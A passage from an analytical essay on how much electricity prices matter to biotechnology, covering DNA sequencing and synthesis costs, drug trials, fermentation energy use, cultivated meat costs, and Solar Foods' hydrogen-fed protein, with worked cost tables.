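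A new method explains the timing. Until late 2007, NHGRI's centres used Sanger sequencing, which reads pieces of DNA separately in thin tubes. In January 2008 they switched to machines that read huge numbers of pieces at once. Each piece was shorter, typically 75 to 150 bases (the chemical letters of DNA) instead of 500 to 600, which made it harder to fit the pieces together. To make up for this, the centres had to read a genome about 30 times over instead of six:

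- Sanger sequencing: 3 billion bases × 6 = 18 billion bases to read
- The newer machines: 3 billion bases × 30 = 90 billion bases to read

The cost of sequencing a genome fell by a factor of 1,250 between 2007 and 2013. If it had halved every two years, as in Moore's law, it would have fallen by a factor of eight. Greenleaf and Sidow (2014), in *The future of sequencing*, credit much of the progress to NHGRI's research funding. The new machines may well use less energy per genome too, but that would be a result of the better sequencing method.

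### Why writing DNA is still expensive

Researchers who want to test a new gene usually order it from a company that makes DNA. The standard chemical process adds one base at a time, and each takes 4 to 10 minutes, according to *Directed assembly of single-stranded DNA fragments for data storage*. A strand of 200 bases therefore takes between 13 and 33 hours. Some strands fail to grow at every step, so the share that reach full length shrinks quickly:

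yield = (success rate per step)^(number of bases)

At a success rate of 99% per base, about 30% of strands reach 120 bases and only 13% reach 200. *DNA storage* puts the practical maximum at around 300 bases. Most genes are longer than that, so companies have to join short strands and remove the ones with errors.

Working on many strands in parallel has cut the cost of writing DNA, as it did for reading. The older process, which makes each strand in its own column, costs 5 to 15 cents per base, according to *Large-Scale de novo Oligonucleotide Synthesis for Whole-Genome Synthesis and Data Storage*. Making thousands of different strands on one chip lowers this to an estimated 0.001 to 0.1 cents per base, according to *Current and Emerging Methods for the Synthesis of Single-Stranded DNA*.

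The price of finished genes has fallen much more slowly. They cost 20 cents per base pair in 2015, when *A Method for Multiplex Gene Synthesis Employing Error Correction Based on Expression* called the cost of synthetic DNA a limiting factor for laboratory experiments. *DNA storage* gives a more recent estimate of 9 cents. At those prices, an order of 100 genes, each 1,000 base pairs long, would have gone from $20,000 to $9,000. Cheaper electricity wouldn't raise the success rate of each step or remove the need to find faulty strands. Researchers are instead working on enzymes that could build DNA faster and with less hazardous chemicals.

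### What holds medicines back

Cheap sequencing has given biologists far more data than they can interpret. NHGRI's estimate of the cost of sequencing a genome excludes most of the analysis, including working out what the differences between people's genes mean. Even when researchers know that a gene contributes to a disease, they may not know how to change its effect safely.

Companies rely mainly on trials to find out whether a drug works. They usually test a new drug in animals and then in three phases of human trials, and most drugs that enter human trials fail. Trials take years because doctors have to recruit patients and wait to see whether they get better. Regulators then review the results. If a company expects a drug to earn $1 billion a year, its energy would cost about $9 million a year at the American industry's average. Each month of delay would postpone $83 million of sales,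 so the company would gain more from finishing its trials a month sooner than from nine years of free energy.

Manufacturing capacity can also run short. Demand for Novo Nordisk's weight-loss drugs exceeded what its factories could produce for several years, and the company responded by buying existing plants and building new ones. Its energy use rose by 23% in 2025, mainly because of the plants it had bought. New plants also need trained staff and regulators' approval. In the cell-therapy model, labour and quality control together cost five times as much as utilities.

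The main obstacle for genetic tests may be getting insurers to pay for them. *Sorry you asked?* examines the effect of two US Supreme Court rulings, in 2012 and 2013, that made such tests harder to patent. It concludes that insurers' rules on coverage and payment affect a test's revenue even more directly than patents do. Those rules would still apply if the test became cheaper to run.

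## Energy in food and chemicals made by cells

Food and bulk chemicals sell for far less per kilogram than medicines, so companies that make them with cells may spend a much larger share of their revenue on energy. American ethanol plants, which mostly feed sugar from maize to yeast, earn about a twentieth as much per kilowatt-hour used as drug makers. How much the price of electricity matters depends mainly on what the cells eat. Yeasts, fungi and most industrial bacteria live on sugar, so sunlight on a farm supplies most of their energy. Animal cells also need amino acids and proteins that make them grow. Some bacteria can live on hydrogen, which a factory can make from water using a lot of electricity.

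### How a fermentation tank uses energy

Industrial fermentation means growing cells in a closed tank of liquid, called the broth. A plant uses energy for five main tasks:

1. **Sterilising.** Steam kills stray microbes in the tank before the chosen cells go in.
2. **Aeration.** Compressors blow air or other gases through the broth.
3. **Stirring.** Motors turn blades that break the gas into small bubbles, which dissolve faster.
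4. **Cooling.** Chilled water carries away the heat from the cells and the stirring.
5. **Drying.** Centrifuges remove most of the water, and heat evaporates the rest.

Fasihi, Jouzi and colleagues (2025), in *Global potential of sustainable single-cell protein based on variable renewable electricity*, give figures for a planned plant. Their study is co-written with Solar Foods, a Finnish company that grows bacteria on hydrogen and sells the dried cells as a protein powder called Solein. The motors would draw 4 kilowatts per cubic metre of broth however fast the cells grow, so:

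stirring energy per kilogram = stirring power per cubic metre ÷ kilograms grown per cubic metre per hour

Stirring takes 4 kWh per kilogram of cells at the present production rate of 1 kilogram per cubic metre per hour. The researchers expect the rate to rise to 1.4 kilograms by 2050, which would reduce the energy for stirring to 2.9 kWh per kilogram. Drying uses another 3.4 kWh of steam per kilogram of powder, and pasteurising and sterilising use 2.3 kWh.

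Heat makes large tanks difficult to run. The hydrogen that goes into a kilogram of powder contains about 17 kWh of energy, and the cells store less than 6 kWh of it. Roughly 11 kWh turns into heat, and stirring adds 4 kWh, so each cubic metre of broth gives off about 15 kilowatts. Solar Foods' first factory has a 20-cubic-metre tank, which would release 250 kilowatts of heat. The next factory's tanks would each hold 200 cubic metres and release 2.5 megawatts.

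The heat grows in proportion to the tank's volume, but the area of wall that can remove it grows more slowly. If both tanks are three times as tall as they are wide, their walls measure about 40 and 180 square metres. Each square metre then has to pass about 6 kilowatts in the small tank and 14 in the large one. Colder water helps only up to a point, since the bacteria grow at 30°C and water freezes at 0°C. Operators of large tanks therefore fit cooling coils inside, pump the broth through a separate cooler, or feed the cells more slowly. The first two options cost money and give stray microbes more places to lodge, while slower feeding reduces how much the tank produces.

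### Fermentation on sugar

Microbes that live on sugar need relatively little electricity. Leger, Matassa and colleagues (2021), in *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently*, calculated how to divide a hectare of sunny land between sugar beet and solar panels to make protein this way. Beet would cover 94% of the land, and panels on the other 6% would power the farm work, sugar extraction and fermentation. At the solar output they assume, this is about 19 kWh per kilogram of protein.

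A rough cost estimate also needs prices for sugar and tanks. *Scale-up economics for cultured meat* (Humbird, 2021) puts glucose at 26 cents per kilogram for large American buyers and an installed, sterile 200-cubic-metre tank at $6.8 million. We assume that 2 kilograms of sugar become 1 kilogram of dry cells, half of it protein, and that the cells grow at 1 kilogram per cubic metre per hour for 8,000 hours a year in a tank 80% full.

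| Input | Amount | Cost per kilogram of protein |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar | 4 kg at 26 cents | $1.04 |
| Tanks | repaid at 15% of their price a year | $1.59 |
| Energy | up to 19 kWh at $44 per MWh | up to $0.84 |

Energy makes up at most a quarter of this total, and less in practice, because the price of sugar already covers the farm's energy. Including labour, buildings and dryers would raise the total and reduce energy's share further. A microbe that grew three times as fast would cut the cost of the tanks by $1.06, which is more than free electricity would save. Tank size matters even more. The tanks would cost $3.50 per kilogram of protein if each held 20 cubic metres and cost $1.5 million, Humbird's price for that size.

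Sugar's share of the cost varies with the organism and the production plant. The review *Fruit Waste Potential for Single Cell Protein Production in Addis Ababa City* reports that feeding microbes food or fruit waste instead of refined sugar lowers costs by 35% to 75%. If the waste is free, sugar makes up roughly that share of the original cost, so it is often the largest expense.

Other products of fermentation, such as amino acids, range from cheap animal-feed supplements to expensive drug ingredients. Humbird fitted a line to their prices and production volumes:

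log₁₀(price in dollars per kilogram) = 3.65 − 0.563 × log₁₀(tonnes made per year)

By this formula an amino acid that the world makes at 1,000 tonnes a year costs about $90 per kilogram, and one made at a million tonnes costs about $1.90. If each took 10 kWh per kilogram to make, electricity at $100 per MWh would be 1% of the first price and more than half of the second. (The line is a correlation, and a low price also attracts more buyers.)

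The price of electricity therefore matters most for products that are already cheap for other reasons. Most proteins that companies make with engineered microbes are not yet cheap. *Thermodynamic Constraints on Electromicrobial Protein Production* cites an estimate that the cost of making such a protein fell from $1 million per kilogram in 2000 to about $100 in 2019.

### Cultivated meat

Cultivated meat consists of animal cells that grow in a tank instead of an animal. Humbird estimated what it would cost to make in a factory with 24 production tanks of 20 cubic metres each and an output of 6,800 tonnes a year:

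| Part of the cost | Dollars per kilogram of meat |
|---|---|
| Amino acids and other main nutrients | 19 |
| Tanks, buildings and other equipment | 12 |
| Growth-promoting proteins | 3 |
| Labour | 1 |
| Filters and other consumables | 1 |
| Utilities | 1 |
| Total | 37 |

Free electricity would save at most $1 in every $37. In a second design, filters continuously remove waste from the broth so that the cells can grow more densely. The meat would cost $51 per kilogram in this design, because available filters can serve tanks of only 2 cubic metres, so the factory would need 96 tanks.

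The biology of animal cells limits the size of the tanks used to grow them. The cells double about once a day, far more slowly than microbes, and they release ammonia and carbon dioxide, which eventually stop their growth. In Humbird's simulation, an ordinary cell line reached only 7 grams per litre before ammonia stopped it. The cost estimates assume an improved line that reaches 110 grams per litre. In tanks of more than 20 cubic metres, carbon dioxide limits even the improved line. Blowing gas through the broth harder could remove the carbon dioxide, but it may kill the cells because they have no rigid wall. Humbird found that costs were lowest with tanks of about 50 cubic metres, a quarter of the size that Solar Foods plans for its bacteria.

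Cheaper nutrients would reduce the cost much more than cheaper power. If amino acids from soybean meal at $2 per kilogram could replace purified ones, the total would fall to about $22 per kilogram, but nobody had yet shown that cells would grow well on soy amino acids alone. Humbird considers $25 per kilogram the highest cost of cells at which the meat could reach a wide market, and at that cost it would still sell for at least $50 per kilogram in shops.

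Energy costs the factory little, but how much it uses is uncertain. In *Environmental Impacts of Cultured Meat* (2024), Risner, Negulescu and colleagues derive 33 megajoules, or 9.2 kWh, per kilogram from Humbird's model. In *Ex-ante life cycle assessment of commercial-scale cultivated meat production in 2030* (2023), Sinke, Swartz and colleagues used data from more than 15 companies to model a factory that makes 10,000 tonnes a year. They attribute about 75% of that factory's energy use to cooling and less than 5% to ventilation, whereas Humbird's utility bill is mainly for clean-room power.

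Sinke and colleagues estimate emissions of over 14 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilogram of meat with the world's average energy mix, and about 4 if the factory alone switches to renewables. If a kilowatt-hour from the average mix causes around half a kilogram of emissions, that difference of about 10 kilograms implies that the factory uses about 20 kWh per kilogram of meat. This is twice the figure from Humbird's model, but at $100 per MWh the electricity would still cost only $2 per kilogram of meat. *What Technological and Economic Elements Must be Addressed to Support the Affordability*, a review of alternative proteins for poorer countries, names electricity among the greatest cost drivers, but neither model supports that claim for the factory itself.

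Much more energy may go into making the ingredients. Risner and colleagues calculated the emissions from Essential 8, a nutrient mixture that laboratories use for stem cells, at 0.066 kilograms per litre. A kilogram of meat grown from cells would need at least 292 litres to supply enough amino acids, which comes to 19 kilograms of emissions if the ingredients are of food or feed quality. Drug-grade chemicals take about 20 times as much energy to make as bulk ones, so the researchers multiplied by 20 to estimate emissions with drug-grade ingredients. The result is more than 380 kilograms, compared with a median of 60 kilograms for meat from beef herds.

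The factor of 20 is a rough average for chemicals in general, and cultivated meat may not need such pure ingredients. In one experiment that Risner and colleagues describe, cells grew on filtered food-grade nutrients, but in small dishes and with added calf serum. Sinke and colleagues assume food-grade or feed-grade ingredients for nearly everything, with soy supplying three-quarters of the amino acids. If all the energy is renewable, they estimate emissions below 3 kilograms, about the same as for efficiently raised chicken. The two studies therefore differ mainly in the purity they assume. If cells do need drug-grade ingredients, higher energy prices would make nutrients cost more for the meat producer.

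More hopeful cost forecasts also depend on nutrients. *Anticipatory life cycle assessment and techno-economic assessment of commercial cultivated meat production* (Swartz, 2021), a summary for the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternative proteins, projects that cultivated meat could compete on cost with some conventional meat by 2030. According to *Entomoculture*, the underlying cost study gets from about $149 to $5.66 per kilogram through a series of optimistic assumptions, using company data that outsiders cannot check. The later review *Scaling Cultured Meat* describes a fall from $22,421 to $116 per kilogram if cheap substitutes replace today's growth-promoting proteins, and then to $18 with further savings. According to another review, *Stem Cells for Cultured Meat*, the lack of measured data from real production limits the accuracy of every projection.

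### Protein from hydrogen

Hydrogen-fed bacteria depend on electricity far more directly. An electrolyser uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The bacteria combine some of the hydrogen with oxygen to get energy, and use that energy to build their cells from carbon dioxide and ammonia. In Solar Foods' design, the carbon dioxide comes from the air and the factory makes its own ammonia.

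The process is attractive mainly because it needs little land or water. Leger and colleagues estimate that a hectare of solar panels in a sunny place could power microbes that make 15 tonnes of protein a year, compared with 2.7 tonnes from microbes fed on a hectare's beet sugar and 1.1 tonnes from soybeans. Sillman, Nygren and colleagues (2019), in *Bacterial protein for food and feed generated via renewable energy*, also found that the process could yield several times as much protein per hectare as soybeans, with about a tenth of the water.

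Fasihi and colleagues calculate that a full-scale plant in 2030 would use 69.3 kWh of electricity per kilogram of protein. It divides up roughly as follows:

| Use | kWh per kilogram of protein |
|---|---|
| Splitting water | 38 |
| Stirring, pumps and other plant equipment | 14 |
| Steam for drying and sterilising | 9 |
| Cooling | 6 |
| Capturing carbon dioxide | 2 |

This is a design figure, and the first factory seems to be less efficient. It assumes that the bacteria consume 1.5 molecules of oxygen for each molecule of carbon dioxide. A lower ratio is better, because oxygen consumed beyond what the bacteria need for growth wastes hydrogen. In October 2025 Solar Foods reported a ratio of 2.7 at the factory, according to Protein Production Technology's *Solar Foods hits full capacity at world-first Factory 01* (2025). If Solar Foods measures the ratio the same way as the study, the bacteria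 need 46% more hydrogen, which would raise the total to about 86 kWh before any extra cooling.

Solar Foods' *Does Solein production consume a lot of energy?* gives an efficiency of about 20% for turning electricity into calories, but the design figure implies 13% at most. The company adds that feeding all of Finland on Solein would take a third of the country's current electricity use. At 13% efficiency, it would take about half.

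### Electricity and the price of soy

At 69.3 kWh per kilogram, the electricity for hydrogen-fed protein costs:

- at $44 per MWh, the average cost of new solar power: 69.3 × $0.044 = $3.05
- at $100 per MWh: 69.3 × $0.10 = $6.93

Soybean meal, the standard protein in animal feed, costs about $1 per kilogram of protein. Makers of human food more often use soy protein isolate, a purified powder. *Fruit Waste Potential* gives its average world price in late 2023 and 2024 as $2.50 to $2.70 per kilogram, or about $3 per kilogram of protein. At the average cost of solar power, the electricity alone would cost as much as the soy isolate. At $100 per MWh, it would cost more than twice as much.

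Protein made by hydrogen-fed cells and sold for $3 would earn about 4 cents per kWh of electricity, compared with about $1.20 for OpenAI. A rise of 4 cents per kWh in the price of electricity would therefore cost as much as all the revenue from the protein.

The manufacturer also has to pay for tanks, electrolysers and staff. In Fasihi and colleagues' cheapest location these cost about $3.20 per kilogram of protein in 2030, at the study's exchange rate of $1.20 to the euro. The most that the manufacturer could afford to pay for electricity is:

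highest workable price = (selling price − other costs) ÷ kWh per kilogram

The table applies this calculation to the two soy prices and the prices Leger and colleagues give for competing proteins. The same calculation for sugar-fed protein uses the rough costs above and leaves out labour and buildings, so its results are too high.

| Protein source and selling price | Revenue per kWh | Highest workable electricity price |
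|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen-fed, at the price of soybean meal ($1) | 1 cent | none, even if power is free |
| Hydrogen-fed, at the price of soy isolate ($3) | 4 cents | none, even if power is free |
| Hydrogen-fed, at the price of pea protein ($5) | 7 cents | $26 per MWh |
| Hydrogen-fed, at the price of whey protein ($7) | 10 cents | $55 per MWh |
| Hydrogen-fed, at the price of mycoprotein ($13) | 19 cents | $141 per MWh |
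| Sugar-fed, at the price of soy isolate ($3) | 16 cents | about $20 per MWh |
| Sugar-fed, at the price of mycoprotein ($13) | 68 cents | about $550 per MWh |

Mycoprotein is the fungus in Quorn, a meat substitute that has been on sale since 1985. It grows on sugar from wheat, and it sells at a high enough price that producers could easily absorb a year of high electricity prices.

Cultivated meat sold at $25 per kilogram would earn about $2.70 per kWh of electricity used, more than OpenAI earns. Humbird estimates that the meat would cost $37 per kilogram to produce, and even free electricity would not lower that to $25. If soy-based nutrients cut the cost to $22, the price of electricity could rise by more than $300 per MWh before the cost reached $25, or by about $150 per MWh if the factory used 20 kWh per kilogram.

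### Whether cheap solar would be enough

Fasihi and colleagues make the most detailed case that it would, at least for human food. They expect protein from hydrogen-fed microbes to cost €4.00 to €4.50 per kilogram at the best sites in 2030 and €2.10 to €2.30 in 2050. They conclude that this protein could compete with soy and pea isolates as early as 2028, but probably not with soybeans as animal feed at current prices.

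The 2030 estimate requires electricity at about €20 to €24 ($24 to $29) per MWh, including the cost of batteries and other ways of coping with variable supply. That is well below the present average for solar power alone, but it may be possible in the Atacama Desert or northern Australia. In Finland, where Solar Foods is based, the estimated 2030 cost of the protein is 36% higher than in the Atacama.

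A hydrogen-fed plant can use cheap midday power better than a data centre can. Its electrolysers use more than half of its electricity and can run when the sun is shining, because the plant can store hydrogen for the night. The fermentation tanks are harder to turn down. They are so expensive that the cheapest design in every location runs them for more than 7,000 hours a year, using batteries or stored hydrogen to keep them going. Keeping them running raises the cost of electricity at sunny sites by up to 54%.

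The comparison with soy depends on which soy price is used. Fasihi and colleagues use soy isolate prices that ranged from €1.80 to €8.10 per kilogram of protein between 2019 and 2023 and had stayed near the top of that range since 2021. The top is almost $10, more than three times the price in *Fruit Waste Potential*, though the two prices may be for different grades or markets. The difference of nearly $7 per kilogram is more than twice the cost of the electricity at $44 per MWh, so the forecast depends more on the price of soy than on the price of solar power.

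Capital costs also limit how much cheaper solar power can lower the cost of the protein. Electricity makes up 37% to 49% of that cost in 2030, and the tanks and related equipment another 24% to 32%. A 10% fall in the cost of solar equipment would make the protein at most 4% cheaper, while a two-percentage-point change in the return investors require would change its cost by 12% to 15%. The researchers also found that the core plant would cost two to five times as much to build as most earlier studies assumed. Those studies relied on designs for a different process, while this one used engineering estimates that Solar Foods had commissioned.

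Leger and colleagues estimate lower electricity use, about 57 kWh per kilogram, but reach a similar view of the market. They put the cost at $4 to $5 per kilogram of protein, which could compete with pea and whey but not with soybean meal or fishmeal. Hydrogen dissolves poorly in water, so the tanks need hard stirring, which adds heat. Bacteria can instead live on methanol, which mixes easily with water, at about the same overall cost. Both teams think that charging farmers and fishing companies for environmental damage would improve the prospects for microbial feed.

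If the optimists are right about cost, electricity supply could become a separate problem. Fasihi and colleagues model production of 27 million tonnes of protein a year by 2050, or 9% of the protein people are likely to eat. At the 61 kWh per kilogram they expect by then, this would take more than 1,600 TWh a year, over three times what all the world's data centres used in 2025. They calculate that the factories would need about 900 GW of solar panels, well over a third of what the world had installed by the end of 2025. They don't expect a shortage of land or electricity to prevent this, and the factories could have their own solar farms in deserts, away from crowded grids.

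### What companies have built

Microbial protein has failed on cost before. Pruteen, an animal feed made from bacteria that live on methanol, went on sale in the 1970s, but its maker later dropped it for financial reasons. Quorn, another microbial protein, has lasted for four decades as human food, a market where protein sells for many times its price in animal feed.

Solar Foods is trying to follow Quorn's path. Its first factory opened near Helsinki in April 2024 and reached its planned rate of 160 tonnes a year in October 2025. Sales have been much lower, at about 6 tonnes in 2025, or 4% of capacity, but this figure is weak evidence because it comes from a reader's comment on Inderes' *Solar Foods demonstration plant provided further evidence of the scalability of Solein*. Sales may have been low partly because the company could not yet sell Solein in the European Union. The EU's food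 safety authority has since found it safe, and final approval should take another seven to nine months, according to Investegate's *Solar Foods receive EFSA positive opinion*.

*Solar Foods proceeds to the final design phase of Factory 02* (Westerholm, 2026) reports that the second factory would make 6,400 tonnes a year, with a first phase of 3,200 tonnes. At the design efficiency, the full plant would use about 275 GWh a year, an average of 31 MW. That is around 4% of a 1 GW data centre's use, so the plant should be much easier to connect to the grid. Its electricity would cost $12 million a year at $44 per MWh and $27 million at $100.

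Investors have been wary of cultivated meat too. Believer Meats shut down in December 2025, within months of US regulators clearing the chicken from its new factory in North Carolina. The closure alone isn't evidence of which cost was too high, but electricity is an unlikely cause if utilities are only about 3% of the total, as in Humbird's model.

Public lenders and agencies are still funding new fermentation plants. The European Investment Bank is financing an expansion of fermentation at the German factory of Planted, which makes meat alternatives (Chakraborty, *Planted secures new production financing for meat alternatives*, December 3, 2026). The Finnish government's funding agency has promised €77.8 million for Solar Foods' second factory, according to FoodBev Media's *Solar Foods secures €77.8m public funding package to advance commercial-scale Solein production*. Solar Foods chose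 the site, in the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, partly because of the price of renewable energy, Food Engineering reports. The company still needs sales contracts and the rest of the money before it decides whether to build.
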